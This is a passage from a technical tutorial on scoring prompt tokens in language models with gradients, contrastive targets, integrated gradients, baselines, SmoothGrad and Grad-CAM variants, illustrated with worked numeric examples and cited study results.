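logit: A = (3 + 1)/2 = 2, B = (1 + 5)/2 = 3

probability: A = (0.25 × 3 + 0.07 × 1)/2 = 0.41, B = (0.25 × 1 + 0.07 × 5)/2 = 0.30

Token B ranks first when the output explained is the logit, but token A ranks first when it is the probability. B raised the logit mostly when the model was already fairly sure, and at that stage even a large rise in the logit hardly changes the probability.

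In a language model, the logit of the chosen token is a common output to explain. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, scored each input token by summing the absolute values of its gradient. Tokens in the instructions scored higher on average than tokens in the text the model had to judge. One instruction was "Is this (0) unacceptable, or (1) acceptable?" Wording like that may well raise the logits of both "0" and "1", so its high score doesn't show that it favoured the answer the model gave.

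The target can also be the whole next-token distribution or the model's uncertainty, rather than a particular token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measured influence on both. In tests that removed tokens, these two targets gave better results than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### Why this token and not that one?

The gradient of a log-probability also equals Σ p_j · (gradient of z_c − gradient of z_j), so it compares the chosen token with every rival at once and gives the likeliest rivals the most weight. A contrastive target compares the chosen token with just one rival, often called the foil. This suits language models because word choice depends on grammar, meaning and tone together, and a non-contrastive map mixes the evidence for all three.

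*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary saliency map tends to score the last word, "from", highest. "From" matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" or "walking" would fit just as well. When the target is the "barking" logit minus the "crying" logit, "dog" stands out. Subtracting the "walking" logit instead makes "stop" stand out.

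The calculation still takes one backward pass, because the difference is a single number. It doesn't need a softmax either, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, in which the shared term cancels. For the dot product of gradient and embedding, the contrastive map is one token's map minus the other's. This doesn't hold for gradient length, because subtracting two gradients and then taking the length generally gives a different result from subtracting their lengths.

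Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They checked how high each ranking placed such words for GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. Contrastive rankings did better overall, while ordinary ones did not always beat random scores. In most cases the advantage grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. The test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

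They also asked 10 graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, in 4,000 trials.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 48.25% |
| Gradient times embedding | 64.00% | 49.75% |
| The same, contrastive | 65.62% | 52.25% |
| Erasing one token at a time | 63.12% | 47.25% |
| The same, contrastive | 64.62% | 52.25% |

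The gain from adding a foil was statistically significant but only about 1.5 percentage points. On GPT-2's mistakes, which are the cases a developer most wants to understand, people with contrastive maps did little better than chance.

#### Token distribution dynamics

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, kept the comparison between a target token and an alternative but dropped the gradient. Their method, token distribution dynamics, relies on the fact that a model can compute next-token probabilities at every position in a prompt. After the first i tokens, let

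r_i = p(target) − p(alternative)

The score of token i is then r_i − r_(i−1), the change in r when that token is added. For the prompt "Joel complains about those", the target might be "drivers" and the alternative "driver". If r is 0.01 after "about" and 0.06 after "those", then "those" scores 0.05. The token scores add up to the final difference and can all be computed in a single forward pass.

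This forward variant can't register much of what "novel" contributes in "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really", because neither "like" nor "hate" is a likely next word after "novel". Feng and colleagues therefore added a backward variant, which starts with the last token alone and adds the earlier ones one by one. The model then always predicts the word after "I really", but the method needs one forward pass per token and feeds the model fragments that start in mid-sentence. A third variant sums the forward and backward scores.

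Feng and colleagues compared the methods by replacing tokens with spaces, starting from the top of each ranking, and measuring the target's probability relative to the alternative. A lower probability is better because it means the ranking found the tokens that supported the target. For LLaMA2-7B, the probability averaged 57.19% with the contrastive gradient times embedding, 52.69% with the forward variant and 52.04% with the combined one.

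The method also works without an alternative, but less well. A companion test puts tokens back in order of rank, and a higher score is better. On GPT-2, the backward variant's score fell from 70.46% to 67.48% when it was given only the target, still above the contrastive gradient's 64.71%. Part of the drop comes from the test, which measures the target against the alternative.

#### Finding a foil

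The grammar tests supplied a foil for every sentence, but real failures seldom come with one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for suitable pairs of tokens in hundreds of wrong answers from small Qwen3 models. Each pair consisted of the first token at which an answer went wrong and a replacement that would have put the model back on a correct path. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Most failures had no pair that met these conditions. The share that did was 17.0% on agent tasks, 19.6% on coding, 20.8% on following instructions and 40.7% on mathematics.

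When Tan and colleagues found a pair of tokens to compare, the map could be informative. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and the smallest model wrote one anyway. They subtracted the logit of "and" from the comma's logit and used the difference as the target, so a token that discouraged the comma should have a negative score. The word "commas" in the instruction had a clearly negative score in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the instruction had little effect on the smaller model.

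On three of the four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues saw a pattern of this sort in most of the usable cases. They judged this by reading the heatmaps, but also found that masking an average of about two top-ranked tokens was enough to turn the model away from the error. Many mistakes in mathematics remained unexplained. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4 and then chose "0" as the next digit instead of "1". The fault probably lay in the model's internal arithmetic, which no ranking of the prompt's tokens would reveal.

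### A whole answer as the target

An analyst may want to explain a sentence or a page instead of one token. A language model assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, and the probability of an answer is the product of these. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

log P(answer) = log p(y1 | prompt) + log p(y2 | prompt, y1) + … + log p(yT | prompt, y1, …, y(T−1))

Once the answer exists, one forward pass over the prompt and the answer gives all T terms. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass from the total gives the gradient for the whole answer at every prompt token. A separate map for each output token takes T backward passes, or 500 for an answer of 500 tokens. If the score is the dot product of gradient and embedding, the single backward pass gives exactly the sum of those 500 maps, but it can't show which part of the answer a prompt token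 influenced.

More elaborate methods may not save this computation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), for example, adds information about how the gradient itself changes. It takes the same summed log-probability as its target but combines scores from each position, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens.

The sum is also biased toward uncertain tokens, because the gradient of a token's log-probability is close to zero when the model gives that token a probability near 1. If several openings to a reply were likely but its substance was nearly certain, the ranking will mostly show which input tokens influenced the opening. It is often better to sum over only the words in question, as the developer did with the quiche recommendation.

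Methods that don't use gradients can also use the summed log-probability. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) score a prompt token by dividing the response's probability given the full prompt by its probability when that token's value is unknown, then taking the logarithm. They calculate the second probability by averaging the response's probability over every token that could fill that position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that knowing the token doubles the probability of the response.

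### When scores cancel

If a hint in a prompt raises the log-probability of one reasoning step by 0.8 and lowers that of another by 0.8, the signed scores add up to zero. This sum correctly measures the hint's effect on the probability of the whole text, but it is misleading as a guide to which steps the hint influenced, because it influenced both. Adding absolute values gives 1.6, which shows the amount of influence but not its direction.

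Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, chose absolute values for this reason. Their method, Step-Saliency, measures how much each step of a long chain of reasoning draws on the steps before it. It works on attention weights, and since a transformer layer has several sets of these, called heads, it averages over them:

influence of token k on token t = average over heads of |attention weight × gradient of t's loss with respect to that weight|

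The loss is −log p of token t, so each generated token has its own target. Xu and colleagues rescale the scores so that the influences on each token sum to 1. For each pair of steps, they then average the scores over all pairs of tokens, one from each step. This reduces a map of thousands of tokens by thousands of tokens to a small table for each layer, with one entry per pair of steps.

They compared right and wrong answers to the same questions from several open reasoning models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In wrong answers, the early layers drew mostly on the current step and the steps next to it, and hardly at all on the question. They call this pattern Shallow Lock-in. In the late layers, the influence of the reasoning faded in all answers, but it faded faster in the wrong ones, a pattern they call Deep Decay. The final summary in those answers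 drew mainly on itself and the last few steps.

To test whether these patterns matter, Xu and colleagues modified the models at run time. In early layers they set a minimum for attention to the question and earlier steps, and in late layers they carried some of each step's internal values into the next. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on the 2024 contest. By their own classification, 72% of the corrected errors involved a forgotten premise or a result the model failed to carry forward.

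As with the classifier of doctors and nurses, acting on the diagnosis helped. But the intervention adjusts attention and internal values, not the saliency scores, and it might help for other reasons. Xu and colleagues call the causal link suggestive. Their map also can't show whether a step supported a conclusion or counted against it.

### Influence that passes through the reasoning

In an early study of this kind, *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used a single token, the final answer, as the target. They examined what changes inside a model when a prompt leads it to write out its reasoning first. They marked the relevant words in 50 questions from each of four datasets and computed gradient scores for those words in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Reasoning lowered the scores on all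 four datasets, although the researchers had expected it to raise them. But the scores varied less when the researchers reworded the questions or ran the model again.

Wu and colleagues suggested that the scores were diluted over a longer text. Another possible reason is that the answer token can draw on the reasoning just before it, so the question affects it indirectly. The model they tested was also too small to benefit much from reasoning, which clearly improved accuracy on only one dataset, from 50% to 64%.

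A prompt can influence an output token indirectly, through the tokens generated before it. The usual approach makes a map for each output token, keeps only the prompt's scores and adds them up, which discards this indirect influence. CAGE, the method Walker and Ewetz (2025) present in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, keeps the scores of earlier generated tokens and traces them back to the prompt.

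Suppose a prompt contains tokens A and B, and the model writes one reasoning token, R, before its answer. The shares of influence are:

R: 0.9 from A, 0.1 from B

answer: 0.1 from A, 0.1 from B, 0.8 from R

Counting only direct influence on the answer, A and B tie at 0.1. Tracing R's share back to the prompt gives:

A = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

B = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

Walker and Ewetz tested this with several scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and report average gains of up to 40% in faithfulness. To make the shares add up to 1, CAGE sets negative scores to zero, since passing them along many paths would produce unstable values and flipping signs. As a result, the ranking leaves out any token that only discouraged something, like "commas" in the earlier example.

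The problem grows in conversations, where one reply may condense several earlier ones. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back turn by turn and tests the results on 685 conversations with known sources. Methods that scored the whole transcript at once recovered 11–38% of the sources, while recursive tracing recovered 82–94%. For models that read images as well as text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) likewise scores how much each earlier token directly contributes to each later one, so image evidence can count even when it affects the answer through the model's reasoning.

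#### Cheaper methods for long outputs

Tracing every output token separately is slow when a model generates thousands of them. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) introduces FlashTrace, which traces a span of output tokens together and runs more than 130 times faster than earlier methods. It then traces the important reasoning tokens back towards the prompt, and even one round of this made its rankings more faithful.

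*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the summed log-probability of a fixed response. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text marker, then divides the difference between the two totals among those tokens in one backward pass. An ordinary gradient can't do this accurately. For example, if a sigmoid model's logit rises from 0 to 4, the log-probability rises by 0.675, but the gradient at the end point is 0.018, which would give a rise of only 0.07. DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs, here 0.675 / 4 = 0.169, and applies the same idea to each operation in the network, so the signed scores add up to the measured difference.

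Because the target includes the reasoning as well as the answer, a prompt token's score includes its effect on the reasoning without recursive tracing. But the ranking then measures influence on the whole response, which may not be what the analyst wants if only the final answer is in doubt.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B by masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring how quickly the response's score fell. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.2321 against FlashTrace's 0.3487, where lower is better. FlashTrace did best on the other three tasks, which all asked the model to find several items in a long text. In a comparison on 16 examples, the two methods took about the same time, 11.40 seconds for DeltaTrace and 12.16 for FlashTrace.

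## Scoring tokens with gradients

Once the analyst has chosen a target, a single backward pass computes a gradient for every token. Each gradient has one number for each dimension of the token's embedding, which makes 4,096 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B. To rank the tokens, the analyst has to reduce each gradient to one score, and the usual ways of doing so can produce opposite rankings.

### From a list of numbers to one score

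For a token with gradient g = (g1, …, gd) and embedding x = (x1, …, xd), the common scores are:

L1 norm = |g1| + … + |gd|

L2 norm = √(g1² + … + gd²)

mean = (g1 + … + gd) / d

gradient × input = g1·x1 + … + gd·xd

The L2 norm is the length of the gradient, and gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. Token A has gradient (3, −4) and embedding (1, 1), and token B has gradient (1, 1) and embedding (2, 1).

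| Score | Token A | Token B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 | A |
| L2 norm | √(9 + 16) = 5 | √(1 + 1) = 1.41 | A |
| Mean | −0.5 | 1 | B |
| Gradient × input | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | B |

The two norms measure how sensitive the target is to a token. Moving A's embedding by 0.01 in the most effective direction raises the target by about 0.05, which is 0.01 times the L2 norm. The L1 norm applies when each number in the embedding may move by the same amount. Raising A's first number by 0.01 and lowering its second by 0.01 raises the target by about 0.07. Neither norm can be negative, so a high value shows that the target is highly sensitive to the token but not whether the token raised or lowered the target.

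Gradient × input estimates each token's contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. By this estimate, setting B's embedding to zero would lower the target by 3, and setting A's to zero would raise it by 1. A positive score therefore marks a token that raised the target, and a negative score marks one that lowered it. Sorting by signed score ranks tokens from those that raised the target most to those that lowered it most, while sorting by absolute value puts the most influential tokens first, regardless of direction.

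The mean is the hardest to justify. It measures how the target responds when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, and that direction has no particular meaning in a language model. Large positive and negative entries in the gradient also cancel out. Several researchers have used the mean anyway, but Bastings and colleagues found it far worse than either norm in tests on BERT.

The name "gradient × input" can also refer to more than one score. Shilpika and colleagues define it as the element-by-element product, which gives a list of numbers for each token: (3, −4) for token A and (2, 1) for token B. Adding up each list gives −1 and 3, as in the table, but taking its L2 norm gives 5 and 2.24, which puts A first again. Two people can therefore run "gradient × input" on the same model and text and get opposite rankings, so it helps to check which version a software library uses.

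### When the gradient is zero

All these scores depend on the gradient at the actual input, so they fail if small changes to that input don't change the output. In the earlier example of a review with two damning words, f = min(1, x1 + x2) and both inputs are 1. Their sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so both gradients are zero, and so is every score in the table above. Removing only one of the words doesn't change f either.

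Gradients can miss an input's influence because of saturation or redundancy. Saturation means that the output has levelled off, which can happen with a single input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole output. Removing the input would reveal its influence, since setting x to 0 takes f to 0. Redundancy means that one input can make up for the loss of another, so removing one token at a time also fails to reveal their influence.

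### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to average the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input b that stands for the absence of information. It moves all the embeddings together, in a straight line, from the baseline to their real values x. With m steps along the way, the score of token i is:

score_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ gradient_i at the point b + (k/m)(x − b), for k = 1 to m

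Here x_i and b_i are the token's real and baseline embeddings, and the dot between the two factors is a dot product.

In the two-word example with a baseline of zero, both inputs equal α when the path is a fraction α complete, and f = min(1, 2α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5. Each word scores 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much f changed between the baseline and the input. This property, called completeness, always holds for the exact integral:

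sum of all scores = f(x) − f(b)

The total change is the sum of many small changes along the path, and each small change divides into a share for every token. Gradient × input scores are not guaranteed to add up in this way outside simple linear models. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, measured the gap between the scores' total and the target logit, scaled so that zero would be a perfect match. The gap for gradient × input was 1.01.

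Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. For f = min(x1, x2) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the path. Adding the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They chose the straight-line path partly because they believed it was the only one that always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer several other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

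The method can still produce useful findings. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. It highlighted "how many" in questions about numbers. It also highlighted "charles" in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, which revealed that the network associated the name with yes-or-no questions.

#### How many steps

Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so people want as few steps as possible. With five steps in the two-word example, two points fall below the cap and three above it. Each word then scores 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1. With 21 steps, ten points fall below the cap and the total is 0.95.

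Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 128 steps for an image classifier. The advice is to compare the total with f(x) − f(b) and add steps if they don't match. A close match shows that the sum is accurate, but not that the baseline was sensible.

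### Choosing a baseline for text

A black image is a natural baseline for a picture because it is a valid input that contains no objects, but text has no obvious equivalent. The usual choices are an embedding of all zeros, the embedding of a mask token (which some models learn to replace with a suitable word) and the embedding of a padding token (a filler used to make texts the same length).

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For text they use the zero vector, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero represents a completely unimportant word. They acknowledge that it doesn't correspond to any valid text. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering example, and offers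 the zero baseline as a speculative explanation.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token. The padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others, whereas the mask embedding has learned to stand in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured the model's output at both baselines for several maximum text lengths:

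| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding token | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

With 100 padding tokens, the scores would add up to the real output minus 1.12, which makes it harder to use them to explain the output. For very short texts, neither baseline gives an output near zero.

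Bastings and colleagues tested how much the choice affects the ranking. They trained BERT classifiers to rely on a planted token that decided the label, and then counted how often each method ranked that token first. With the logit as the target, the results for integrated gradients were:

| Baseline | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 29% | 59% | 41% |
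| Mask token | 71% | 99% | 69% |
| Padding token | 79% | 28% | 36% |

Some baselines found the planted token nearly every time, while others missed it most of the time. The padding token did best on one dataset and worst on the other two. With an LSTM, an older kind of network, all the baselines found the token almost every time. A baseline that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

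Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, and on BERT the zero baseline gave exactly the same results as plain gradient × input. This is probably because BERT first rescales each embedding to a standard size. Halving all the embeddings therefore doesn't change what the later layers receive, and their input stays the same along the path until the embeddings are almost exactly zero. The output jumps there, and evenly spaced steps miss the jump. The completeness check would reveal this problem, because the scores would not add up to the change in output.

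#### Baselines for models that write text

Most large language models are trained to predict the next token, without mask tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such models have no proper baseline for integrated gradients, because they were never trained to treat a zero vector or padding as missing information. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, trained to generate text by filling in masked positions. Its mask embedding therefore represents "no information at this position", and they use it as the baseline.

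This argument is good for the two ends of the path but weaker for the points between them, since an embedding halfway between the mask and "film" doesn't match any token the model saw in training. The four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues track concern the human-readable concepts built into the model, so they don't test the token scores either.

Some variants change the path. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes Sequential Integrated Gradients as giving each word its own baseline, in which a mask replaces that word and all the others stay in place. This keeps the input closer to real text, but it brings back the problem with redundant words. In the two-word example, f stays at 1 while either word alone moves from zero to its real value, so both words score zero. In general, if only one word moves, then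 by completeness its score equals the output with the word minus the output with the mask in its place, which two forward passes can compute directly.

If a model has no mask token, it is sensible to compute the scores with at least two baselines and check whether the same tokens rank highest. If they don't, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline.

### SmoothGrad

Gradients can also change erratically between inputs that are nearly identical. *SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with this by adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the resulting maps. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to steer a model's output, writes the same formula for token embeddings:

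smoothed gradient_i = (1/n) Σ gradient_i at the point x + noise_j, for j = 1 to n

The analyst then reduces the averaged gradient to one score in the usual way. Reducing each gradient before averaging can give a different score. If two noisy copies give gradients of (3, −4) and (−3, 4), the average is (0, 0) and its length is zero, which correctly indicates that the token has no consistent effect. Averaging the two lengths instead gives 5.

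For images, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Embeddings have no such fixed range, so the same amount of noise may be negligible in one model but move a token's embedding past its nearest neighbours in another. The noise level therefore needs tuning for each model.

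SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation. In the two-word example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input would almost never lower their sum from 2 to below 1, so the averaged gradients remain zero. Applying SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients solves this problem but takes much more compute. The original paper found that this combination made image maps more visually coherent, but visual coherence is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. *GrAInS* compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients and found integrated gradients the most reliable for its own purpose, both on language models and on models that also take images as input.

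### Getting past flat regions in one backward pass

Integrated gradients takes dozens of passes because it samples the slope at many points. Changing the backward pass itself takes less compute. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which replaces each unit's gradient with its average slope between a reference input and the real one. DeltaTrace later did the same for language models. In the two-word example with a zero reference, the sum goes from 0 to 2 while f goes from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 0.5 and each word scores 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

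Layer-wise Target Propagation, a method by Jantsch and colleagues, needs no reference input. It carries the direction that raises the target token's logit back through the network to the embeddings, then computes the scores with a dot product. At certain nonlinear units, it replaces the slope with the unit's output divided by its input. If the cap in the two-word example receives 2 and returns 1, this ratio is 0.5 and both words again score 0.5.

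Such rules can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues identified in DeepLIFT. For example, min(1, x1 + x2) can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At our input the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the ratio is zero and both words now score zero. Integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 in both versions.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines three measures to score tokens in models that generate text: how information moves between tokens across the layers, second derivatives that describe how the gradient changes, and the information lost when a token is masked. Second derivatives can detect curvature and interactions that a gradient misses, but they don't help where the function is completely flat, because they are also zero there.

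#### Does the extra computation pay off?

Two comparisons from 2026 reached different conclusions. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested gradient scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by randomly blanking embeddings, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be kept. Plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients averaged 0.500, 0.504 and 0.504 on one model and 0.467, 0.467 and 0.458 on the other. Random scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365. All three methods beat random scores, but integrated gradients did no better than gradient × input despite its additional passes.

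Jantsch and colleagues tested token-scoring methods on Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the probability of the correct answer when only the top-ranked tokens remain with its probability when those tokens are blanked. On reading-comprehension questions, integrated gradients scored 61.61, gradient × input 29.15 and plain gradients −3.27, against 1.75 for random scores. Their own method scored 74.78.

The tests differ in how they blank tokens, which may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and Chan also used only 16 steps for integrated gradients, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so their result may understate how well the method performs. Neither comparison supports using integrated gradients on a large model without checking that it beats the one-pass scores on the same task.

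### From token scores to a ranking of words

The methods score tokens, but readers want scores for whole words, and the way token scores are combined can change the ranking. Suppose "unwatchable" is split into "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, while "film" is a single token with a score of 0.5. Adding the scores gives "unwatchable" 0.6 and ranks it first. Averaging them gives 0.2 and taking the highest gives 0.4, and both rank "film" first.

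Addition is the natural choice for gradient × input and integrated gradients, because these scores represent shares of a total and adding them preserves it. Pieces with opposite signs will partly cancel, which is correct for the word's net contribution. For L2 norms, addition favours words that the tokenizer happens to cut into many pieces. A more consistent method joins the gradients of all the pieces into one long list and takes its length:

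√(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.42

This measures how sensitive the target is to the word's pieces when they can all change at once. Averaging has the opposite bias to adding, because uninformative pieces dilute an informative one.

Splitting a word into tokens may also affect the scores in ways that no formula for combining them can undo. Shilpika and colleagues scored prompts that labelled their parts "Passage" and "Question". "Passage" scored lower than "Question" in the models they compared, which split "Passage" into two tokens but kept "Question" whole. Their scores come from probabilities instead of gradients, and the two labels differ in other ways, but the result is a reason for caution when a split word ranks below an unsplit one.

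#### Special tokens

The input also contains tokens that nobody typed, such as markers for the start of the text or for the user's turn. These can take up a large share of the score and push real words down the ranking. With norms or gradient × input, the analyst can leave them out of the ranking, ideally after noting their share of the score.

Integrated gradients allows a neater solution, which is to put the same markers in the baseline as in the real input. Then x_i − b_i is zero for each marker, and so is its score. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with the start and end markers in their translation system, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* does it with the special tokens of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The same method works for ordinary text. To find out which words of a review mattered, the analyst can keep the instructions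 in the baseline and replace only the review, so that the scores add up to the effect of the review alone.

### Cost, memory and software

The table gives the number of passes for one target, with m steps, n noisy copies and t tokens.

| Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm, L2 norm or mean | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | n | n |
| Integrated gradients | m | m |
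| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | n × m | n × m |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | t × m | t × m |

Checking completeness takes one more forward pass, to compute the output at the baseline. With 50 steps on a 100-token prompt, integrated gradients needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, and the sequential version needs 5,000 of each.

Memory is often the tighter limit, because the intermediate results that a backward pass needs grow with the length of the text. Software can run several steps of integrated gradients at once, since they don't depend on one another, but each step adds its own intermediate results. Huang and Chan therefore ran 8 of their 16 steps at a time. They fitted the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, they used an 80-gigabyte card and compressed the weights to 4 bits each. Turning off gradients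 for the model's weights also saves a good deal of memory, since the scores need only the gradients for the embeddings.

Two open-source libraries cover most of these methods. Captum provides them for models built in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, and Inseq is designed for models that generate text. Shilpika and colleagues could not use Inseq on the OLMo models because it did not yet support them. Both libraries need access to the model's internal calculations, so they work on models with downloadable weights but not on models that a company offers only through a chat window or a text-only interface.

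## Scoring tokens inside a transformer with Grad-CAM variants and attention

Gradient × input and integrated gradients score tokens at the embeddings, before information mixes between positions. Grad-CAM scores an inner layer instead, which works for images because a cell in the last feature map still corresponds to a known patch of the picture. In a transformer, a Grad-CAM score for an inner vector measures how much that position mattered but does not identify which token's information made it matter.

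Suppose a review calls a film "not good", and an early layer copies the negation into the position of "good". Later layers can then predict "negative" from that position alone. A Grad-CAM map computed at those later layers would rank "good" as the strongest evidence for "negative" and give "not" a score near zero.

### A class activation map for BERT

The simplest adaptation keeps one score per position and accepts this problem. Lee (2022), in *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection*, gave BERT the ending that CAM requires, which averages the final vectors over all positions and applies one linear layer. The score of position l for class c is:

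M_c(l) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(l)

Here f_k(l) is the k-th number in the final vector at position l, and w_k^c is the weight of that number for the class. As with CAM on images, these scores are exact contributions of the final vectors.

Lee used about 45,000 news articles. The real ones came from Reuters and the fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. A linear layer on top of an unmodified BERT classified 96.9% of the test articles correctly. Lee then coloured the 10% of words with the highest scores in some example articles. These were mostly formal words and phrases in real news, and informal words and punctuation such as "@" and "!" in fake news.

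If the classifier relies on style, anyone who writes fake news in the style of Reuters could fool it. But Lee didn't delete the coloured words to see whether the prediction changed. Lee also found that BERT's layers had made the vectors within one article more alike, as one would expect when the layers mix information between tokens. A high score at "!" may therefore reflect information from the rest of the sentence.

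### Mapping scores back to tokens

BERT and RoBERTa learn language by filling in masked words. The part of the model that makes these guesses, called the language-model head, turns a final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, use this head to estimate which tokens an inner vector represents. Their method has five steps:

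1. Run the text through the classifier and keep the vectors at layer l.
2. Multiply each number in those vectors by its gradient, and add up the products at each position.
3. Run the same vectors through the language-model head.
4. Keep only the probabilities of tokens that appear in the input, and use them to share out each position's score.
5. Add up the shares each token receives, and replace negative totals with zero.

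In symbols, with h_ik for the k-th number in the vector at position i and g_ik for its gradient:

score of token j = ReLU(Σ_i P(j at position i) · Σ_k g_ik · h_ik)

Hou and Castanon call the scores in step 2 Grad-CAM, but they multiply each vector by its own gradient instead of by the average gradient, which is closer to HiResCAM.

Take "not good" again, and suppose step 2 gives the position of "not" a score of 2 and the position of "good" a score of 4. The head gives the first position probabilities of 0.8 for "not" and 0.1 for "good", and the second position 0.5 for "not" and 0.4 for "good". Then:

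not = 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.6

good = 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.8

The ranking has reversed, and "not" now comes first. If a word occurs twice, both occurrences get the same score, because the head predicts tokens, not positions.

The head was trained on the last layer of the original model, but the method also relies on it for earlier layers and after the model has been adapted to a new task. Hou and Castanon conjecture that it works in these cases. A second problem is that the head may give "good" a high probability because the word would fit that position, whether or not the word contributed to the vector.

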